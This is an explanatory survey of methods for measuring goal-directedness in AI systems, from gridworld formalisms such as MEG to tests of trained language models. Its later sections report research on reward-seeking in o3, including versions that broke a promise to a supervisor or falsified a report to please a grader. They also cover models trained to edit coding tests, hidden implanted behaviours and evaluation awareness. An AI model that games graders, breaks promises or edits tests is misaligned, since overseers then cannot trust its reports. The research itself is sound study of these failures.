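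One proposed correction doubles the penalty on a goal of ℓ bits, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). Suppose a set of reflexes takes 40 bits to describe and the goal of acting on those reflexes takes 45. Under the doubled penalty, this artificial goal would count as 90 bits. A real goal that takes 10 bits would count as only 20, and could still score better than a long list of reflexes.

An online reviewer of the paper considered this penalty ad hoc, because nothing explains why it should be exactly double and because it also counts against goals that aren't artificial. The choice can change the result, since a goal of 25 bits beats 40 bits of reflexes under the single penalty but loses under the double one. The gridworld experiments don't test either prior, because they all use the hand-picked contexts and goals.

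The reviewer also worried that a trivial goal, such as a constant utility function, might seem to predict any behaviour perfectly because every action is optimal for it. The paper's formulas avoid this problem by dividing the probability evenly among equally good actions, so a constant utility function predicts no better than random guessing.

The reviewer also objected that a system may pursue a goal badly in ways that are not random. An average chess player playing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but her mistakes come from what she fails to see. The general theory partly allows for this, because the agent's model of its environment may be wrong and may improve with experience. In the gridworld, though, the agent models included the whole map, and all errors were random.

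### The binary choice and the rock

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to defining agency by compression. A single choice between two options leaves almost nothing to compress. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so the rock that happens to fit a pipe might pass as an agent trying to block the water. Orseau and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but their formulas suggest one. We can test it on the controller with two candidate goals, reaching the cheese and ending in the right square.

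In training, the cheese is always on the right and the controller always moves right. After T trials, the device mixture and both goals each give the record a probability of 1/(T + 1). The probability of an agent therefore stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts, and neither goal is more likely than the other. Kenton and colleagues are right that nothing can be compressed here.

Suppose the observer sees n trials with the cheese on each side. The device mixture learns each response separately and gives a consistent controller a probability of 1/(n + 1)². The agent mixture gives it about 1/(2(2n + 1)). Each mixture gives "always right" the same probability as "go to the cheese".

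| Trials observed | Probability of an agent | Odds for the better-fitting goal over the other |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, cheese always on the right | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 20, half with the cheese on each side | 74% | 184,756 to 1 |
| 100, half with the cheese on each side | 93% | about 10²⁹ to 1 |

More trials provide some evidence of agency, but only because the device mixture has to learn the two responses separately and so predicts worse than the agent mixture, which has a single error rate for both. A device model with the rule "move to the side where the cheese appears" and one error rate would predict as well as the cheese goal. The method is much better at telling the two goals apart once the observer has decided that the system has one of them.

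A prior based on description length would help answer the objection about the rock. A controller with jammed steering would also score 93%, which seems to support the objection, but "always right" would be one of the shortest device descriptions. The rock's description is even shorter, because "it stays as it is" describes its behaviour completely, while a goal about water would require extra bits. A system with many varied responses is unlikely to fit a simple goal by accident. If a goal determines the best of two options in each of 30 situations, a random set of responses matches it with probability 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

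AlphaGo's policy network is a better test case than the rock, on which the two definitions may not really differ. Assuming that the network aims to win makes its behaviour much shorter to describe, so Orseau and colleagues would classify it as an agent. The frozen network wouldn't adapt if the rules of Go changed, so Kenton and colleagues would classify only the process that trained it as an agent. Somebody about to play against the network would find Orseau and colleagues' classification more useful.

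### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues drop the comparison with devices and measure how much a goal improves on random guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), applies to a policy and a utility function U. An observer calculates it in three steps:

1. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy represents a system that pursues U with a certain degree of success and has no other tendencies.
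2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actions.
3. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

For a policy π, this gives

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/A))],

where A is the number of available actions and the sum runs over all the decisions. For a single decision, π_β is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. The observer doesn't have to assume a value for β, because she uses whichever value gives the best predictions. With β = 0 the model acts at random, and an infinite β means that it always takes a best action.

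In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives "towards" the same probability and scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, more than guessing. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction scores 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, more than guessing. The maximum score is log A for each decision, where A is the number of available actions, so larger problems allow higher scores.

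Fitting β also removes the effect of the units of utility. Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese, and its utility is 1 for reaching it and −1 otherwise. With β fixed at 1, the model would predict that it goes towards the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling the utilities would raise this to 98%, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed although nothing about it had changed.

A system that can't affect U always scores zero, since every policy then achieves the same utility and the most random one predicts the system's actions no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard question whether this result covers a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Its moves have effects, but they all lead to the same utility. The definition gives zero here too, because effects count only if they change the utility.

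The best value of β may be negative, which means the system avoids what U rewards. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can give such systems a negative score by multiplying MEG by −1 whenever the system does worse than a random policy.

### The controller's score in bits

The next table applies the version with signs to the controller on the icy floor. The ice does not change these scores, because a higher β can compensate for the smaller difference between the expected utilities of the two moves.

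| Policy | Cheese always on the right: either objective | Cheese on each side half the time: reaching the cheese | Cheese on each side half the time: ending in the right square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid the cheese | −1 | −1 | 0 |

On the training data, "always right" and "go to the cheese" both score the full 1 bit for both objectives. A controller that made occasional errors would score a little less. If the cheese is on each side half the time, "always right" moves towards it in half the trials. Any model that predicts the controller will seek or avoid the cheese then does worse than guessing, so the best β is 0 and the score for the cheese objective is 0.

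Intermediate cases are easy to misread. If the cheese is on the left in 2% of trials, the "always right" controller still moves towards it 98% of the time and scores 0.86 bits for the cheese objective. Someone who tested only the supplied objective would probably conclude that the controller's goal is the cheese. But the controller scores the full 1 bit for the objective of ending in the right square, and over 100 trials the difference adds up to 14 bits, or odds of about 18,000 to 1. Its average utility falls only 0.01 below the maximum. Behaviour in a rare situation can therefore be strong evidence about the goal even when it hardly affects the training score, as long as someone has thought of the other candidate.

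If the observer doesn't know the utility function, she can calculate MEG for every function in some class and take the highest score. For example, she might consider every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Because units don't matter, these reduce to three: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent.

### A cliff and a growing goal

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends partly on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues therefore calculate values backwards from the last decision, assuming the system is equally prone to error at each step. To find β, they compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the model, raising β if the real policy does better and lowering it if it does worse. When the utility function is unknown, they represent it with a neural network, which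 they adjust at the same time as β.

They tested both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system has to get from the top left corner to the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and wind sometimes blows the system an extra square upwards. The system gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on each cliff square and loses 1 on every other square. In one experiment, they added random moves to a good policy.

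| Share of random moves | MEG for the supplied reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But an optimal policy for a goal of one square scored 37.8 for its own reward, so making even a tenth of the moves random seems to have removed most of the evidence for that goal. This is probably because a few random moves next to a cliff reduce the average utility to that of a much less competent system, and the fitted model then predicts many more errors than the policy makes. MEG for a known goal can therefore be low because a system makes occasional errors in a dangerous place.

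In the other experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges and found an optimal policy for each size.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the supplied reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it provides less evidence that the system was trying to. The score for the supplied reward falls overall, although it rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the optimal policy consistently heads for the nearest part of the goal, and a utility function that rewards only those squares makes sharper predictions.

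In this case, the policy is optimal for the supplied objective, even though a narrower goal fits its behaviour best. A better fit for some other utility function therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. An investigator also has to find a situation where the two goals conflict, for example by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the system heads for the others.

In the first row, the supplied reward depends only on the system's position, and so do the functions the neural network can represent. A perfect search should therefore have scored about 37.8 or higher, but the average result was 34.3. The search may stop at a function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a low score doesn't prove that no goal fits.

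### Other ways to score a policy

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask how many goals would lead to a given policy. They generate random reward functions and find a good policy for each. A policy's score is the probability of getting it this way divided by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random.

The controller's score depends on which reward functions are allowed. If each square gets a random reward whether or not it has cheese, "always right" is optimal half the time. Choosing at random among the four policies would produce it a quarter of the time, so its score is 2. If the reward depends only on whether the controller reaches the cheese, and the cheese sometimes appears on each side, "always right" is never optimal and its score is 0. If each combination of square and cheese position gets its own random reward, all four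 policies are equally likely to be optimal, so each scores 1.

In larger environments, Xu and Rivera estimate the score by training a classifier to recognise which policies came from reward functions. They tested this in 10,000 small random environments. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the system in the same state. Policies derived from rewards did this less often. They also tended to move to states from which more states were reachable, which Xu and Rivera connect with power-seeking. Because the classifier relies on these patterns, it could overlook a system whose goal is to stay where it is.

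They compare their method with a definition by Kosoy, which weighs goals by their complexity and is much harder to compute. In her definition, a goal should be much simpler than any policy that achieves it equally well. This rules out the artificial goal of behaving exactly as the system does, because that goal is as complicated as the policy. It also rules out jammed steering, but it would exclude the cheese-seeking controller too, because that controller's policy is about as simple as its goal. Kenton and colleagues' objection about binary choices therefore also applies here.

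Two works separate a system's aims from its opportunities and abilities. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an intention quotient, which is high if a policy is close to the best one for achieving some outcome. It also defines the agency of a situation as the difference between what the best and worst policies would achieve. On the icy floor this difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If a coin toss decided every move, the difference would be 0 and a high quotient would not be evidence of intention. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with the best it could do given its abilities, so a system with poor abilities can still get a full score if it makes full use of them.

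### What the observer has to supply

All of these measures require candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues listed the candidate goals they considered. MacDermott and colleagues searched a large class of functions, but only functions of variables they had chosen to record. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the right square and the controller is attracted to the light. An observer who considers only the cheese will get a score of 0 and may conclude that the controller has no goal.

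Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because if the utility function can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including that of a controller with jammed steering. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would therefore be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. They recommend choosing variables other than the system's actions, such as the states of its environment.

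The observer can detect that a system has a goal without identifying its ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. For example, if the controller goes to the right square to recharge its battery, measuring its position is enough to find evidence of a goal. But the score would be the same if reaching the right square were its ultimate goal, so MEG can't separate means from ends in such cases. Kenton and colleagues' terminal edges are designed to do so.

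To work out which actions a goal would favour, the observer also needs to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Orseau and colleagues get this information from the map of their gridworld, and MacDermott and colleagues get it by running other policies in the same environment.

Finally, the observations must include situations where the candidate goals favour different actions. In the lamp example, placing the cheese on the left rules it out as the goal, but the light and the right square both still score 1 bit, so distinguishing them requires moving the lamp.

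Even with suitable candidates, the score depends on how often each situation occurs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and then spend their time in different places. They suggest that measuring MEG after changes to the environment, as in the causal test, might help separate true goals from those that merely correlate with them in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

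## Tests for goals in trained language models

A language model may do a task badly because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. MEG can't separate these cases, since it depends only on how well a goal predicts the model's actions. Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues separate them in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They first measure what a model can do, and then how much of that ability it uses when pursuing a goal stated in its prompt.

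### Abilities that models leave unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the average score of random actions, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A model that does so scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the error, and averaging sixteen halves it again.

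To estimate R*, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who makes errors of that size and always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, two random ones have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total of 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17.25 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, the model's score is its gain over random choice divided by the builder's gain, which is 1.5/2.25, or about 0.67. The 0.25 cm between the builder's average and 17.5 cm doesn't count against the model, because it comes from errors in measurement.

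The researchers also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the models had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. A fourth task combined measuring, planning and building. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

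Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor design. GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but lost this advantage when it also had to plan them.

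Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. When the researchers encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but remained far below what its abilities allowed.

These models are now well out of date, so the method matters more than the scores. A weakness of this method, and of other tests of a single goal, is that the same policy can score differently in different environments. In training, the three-square controller's policy, "always right", reaches the cheese with probability 0.75. Random moves reach it with probability 0.5, and no policy does better than 0.75, so the controller scores 1 for the goal of reaching the cheese. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the controller scores 0.

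That second score assumes the controller can see the cheese. If it can't, the best it could do is also 0.5, and the formula divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for a system's abilities may deal with odd cases such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese, but the formula is undefined for the stone too.

A low score also has more than one possible explanation. Developers may have trained a model to answer briefly or finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such aims could conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one measurement may pursue any goal only weakly, or it may be pursuing brevity. The score shows that the stated goal doesn't fully account for the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify what other goal, if any, the model is pursuing.

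### Maps inside the network

Arghal and colleagues combined a behavioural test with measurements of a network's internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. The model made 3,000 attempts on grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes.

The behavioural criterion was the share of moves that lay on a shortest path to the goal. It fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in empty rooms to 67% in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. (A policy like "always right" would fail this check, because reflecting the grid puts the goal on the other side.)

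The model was less reliable when a grid contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed through a key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agents that collected more keys than they could use had learned a similar preference, but from the game itself, where keys were usually valuable.

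To find out what the model represents, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. The probe's predictions were correct about 70% of the time. It located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls.

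The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the map that the probe had decoded.

| Density of walls (0 = empty, 1 = maze) | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Of the mistakes on the real grid, share that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
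| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The model's behaviour agrees fairly well with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best ones on the decoded map, and so were 58% of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, though, because only four moves are possible.

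The real grid usually predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. If the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, one would expect the reverse. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares for the goal and for the model, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But every extra candidate also gives a move another chance to count as correct.

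The probes decoded maps with 75% accuracy before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards. A second kind of probe, which predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 42% of the time before reasoning and 66% afterwards, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning. After reasoning, the network's activity therefore seems to carry less information about the layout and general route, and more about the next step.

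A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model used the information by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or starting square was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions their probes had read, had no effect.

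Even a perfect account of what a model represents would not show which goals it has. A controller that always moves right might represent the position of the cheese accurately and ignore it. To find out which of two outcomes a model steers towards, an experimenter still has to see what it does when they require different actions.

### What the grader wants and what the user wants

Højmark and colleagues created such a conflict for language models. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one transcript, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

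One could look for reward-seeking by reading a model's reasoning, but models don't always put it into words. In the researchers' tests, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. The researchers therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards.

To change these beliefs, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents that treated an invented fact as true, then continued training the model under study on this text. The documents described only what the grader rewards, never how AI models behave, because the model under study might otherwise imitate what it had read.

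In early experiments, the researchers taught each model about one party's preference at a time, which did not work. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required a certain way of writing lists in code. The model started to write lists that way because it inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that adopts a style its grader rewards may do so because it assumes that users like the style too.

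They solved this problem by putting two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the opposite. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues define the grader gap as

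rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

The table shows the gap for three idealised models.

| Model | First copy writes | Second copy writes | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | Comprehensions | Loops | 1 |
| Always follows the user | Loops | Comprehensions | −1 |
| Has a fixed habit of writing comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | 0 |

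The researchers used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. For each choice, there were six pairs of parties and two directions per pair, so they finetuned 36 copies of every version of o3. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. For each of the three pairs that included the grader, there was a probability above 99.9% that the average gap had grown between the earliest and latest versions. The gaps for the other pairs changed much less. But on coding tasks that also contained an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

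### Promises that depend on the grader

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

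| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually report gaps in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further. Changing the early version's beliefs about the grader roughly doubled the odds that it would break its promise, while for the late version the odds rose by a factor of about 68. The pattern was similar when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report to a regulator.

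The late version's 9% comes from a condition in which the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader favoured honesty. The model kept its promise because of the grader's preference, but an evaluator who saw only this condition could easily conclude that the model was honest.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the growing gap. The most serious is that later versions recall the documents more often, which they do even among answers with equally long reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers in which a model had correctly recalled a preference, the average gap still grew. However, on the ten sets of tasks added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early version's answers met this condition, so the check rests on little data. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

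### Changing a believed consequence

This experiment closely resembles a mechanism intervention, which changes the consequences of actions to see whether a policy adapts. Højmark and colleagues instead change what a model has learned about the link between its code and the grader's score, leave the real link unchanged, and observe the model's choice. The equivalent for the mouse on the icy floor would be to convince it that the cheese had moved.

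With most trained systems, an experimenter can see adaptation only by repeating the training, and then tends to recover the objective that the training supplied. Finetuning on documents avoids this problem. The model learns to predict text and receives no score for its code, so the finetuning does not reward it for favouring the grader. If the model still favours the grader, the tendency probably comes from its earlier training. This inference assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs. The researchers have some evidence for this, but did not compare the original and finetuned models across a wide range of unrelated prompts.

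The experiment doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake. A model might seek approval to avoid being modified, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both cases. Following the causal account, an experimenter could distinguish them by teaching the model that the grader's scores no longer affect anything, then checking whether it still tries to please the grader. If it does, it values approval for its own sake.

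Neither this experiment nor the studies with blocks and grids use optics or open games. The table of idealised models can still be read as a partial measurement of a selection relation, although Højmark and colleagues don't describe it that way. The two choices are comprehensions and loops, and each outcome is a pair of numbers, the grader's approval followed by the user's. In the first copy's context, comprehensions lead to (1, 0) and loops to (0, 1). In the second copy's context, these outcomes are swapped. Argmax on the first number describes a model that follows the grader, and argmax on the second describes one that follows the user. This notation makes explicit that the model chooses according to the context it believes it is in, but adds no new way to measure the choice.

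### Scoring tests against a known answer

Nobody knows the right answer for o3 in advance, so Højmark and colleagues checked their method by training three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three copies. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for the copies trained to please the grader and the leadership, but indicated that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

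The researchers attribute this error to weak training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training only partly reversed that. Compared with the original, the copy had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. Changes between two versions of a model are therefore more trustworthy than a single reading, and the main finding about o3 is such a change.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which it had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

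In all these checks, the experimenters knew which goals to compare. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem, in which an investigator must work out what is wrong with a model without a list of candidates. The researchers gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation or a habit of flattery. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

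The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the implanted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Getting the model to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
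| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Reading reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools outperformed ordinary chat only when a second language model, rather than the investigator, wrote many varied prompts for them. Petri did badly overall but found some behaviours that ordinary chat usually missed. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports, the investigator identified models that defer too much to users, compared with 17 without them.

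Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that came from documents. When the behaviours came from example conversations and the model had also had the stronger training against confessing, the tool was little better than ordinary chat. Similarly, tools for examining a network's internal activity raised the success rate from 40% to 47% for one group of models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations.

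The same success rates therefore may not apply to a goal that arose by accident during ordinary training. Many of the 14 behaviours are also not goals in the sense of outcomes a system steers towards. Flattery, for instance, may be just a habit. The investigator only had to describe what a model does, not establish whether the model would change its actions to achieve the same result in other circumstances.

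### Where the tests can fail

The test used by Højmark and colleagues can detect a preference only between parties they thought to include. They note that something else, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object that both behavioural and internal methods assume someone can list the possible goals. The investigator used by Sheshadri and colleagues can generate its own list, but even with ten guesses and the best tool, it missed the implanted behaviour in 42% of runs.

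Beliefs that researchers instil may also fail to take hold. After finetuning on documents that set EU law against OpenAI's leadership, the model trained to please that leadership correctly recalled what the law required only 27% of the time. After finetuning on the documents about the law alone, it always did. So the model could learn the fact, but the conflict interfered with its answers. Sometimes it recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the answer it predicted the leadership would want. A goal trained into a model earlier can therefore distort the beliefs that an experimenter needs to control.

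Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the results became reliable. So a negative result for a new model may mean that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the procedure did not suit it.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues used finetuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. When they did put a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test in one transcript and wrote the code the user wanted. A model loyal to the user would do this, but so would a reward-seeker that thought the real grader was checking for loyalty. The researchers found no clear sign that their models doubted the finetuning documents, but they expect more capable models might.

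Recent models seem to act on suspicions that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.
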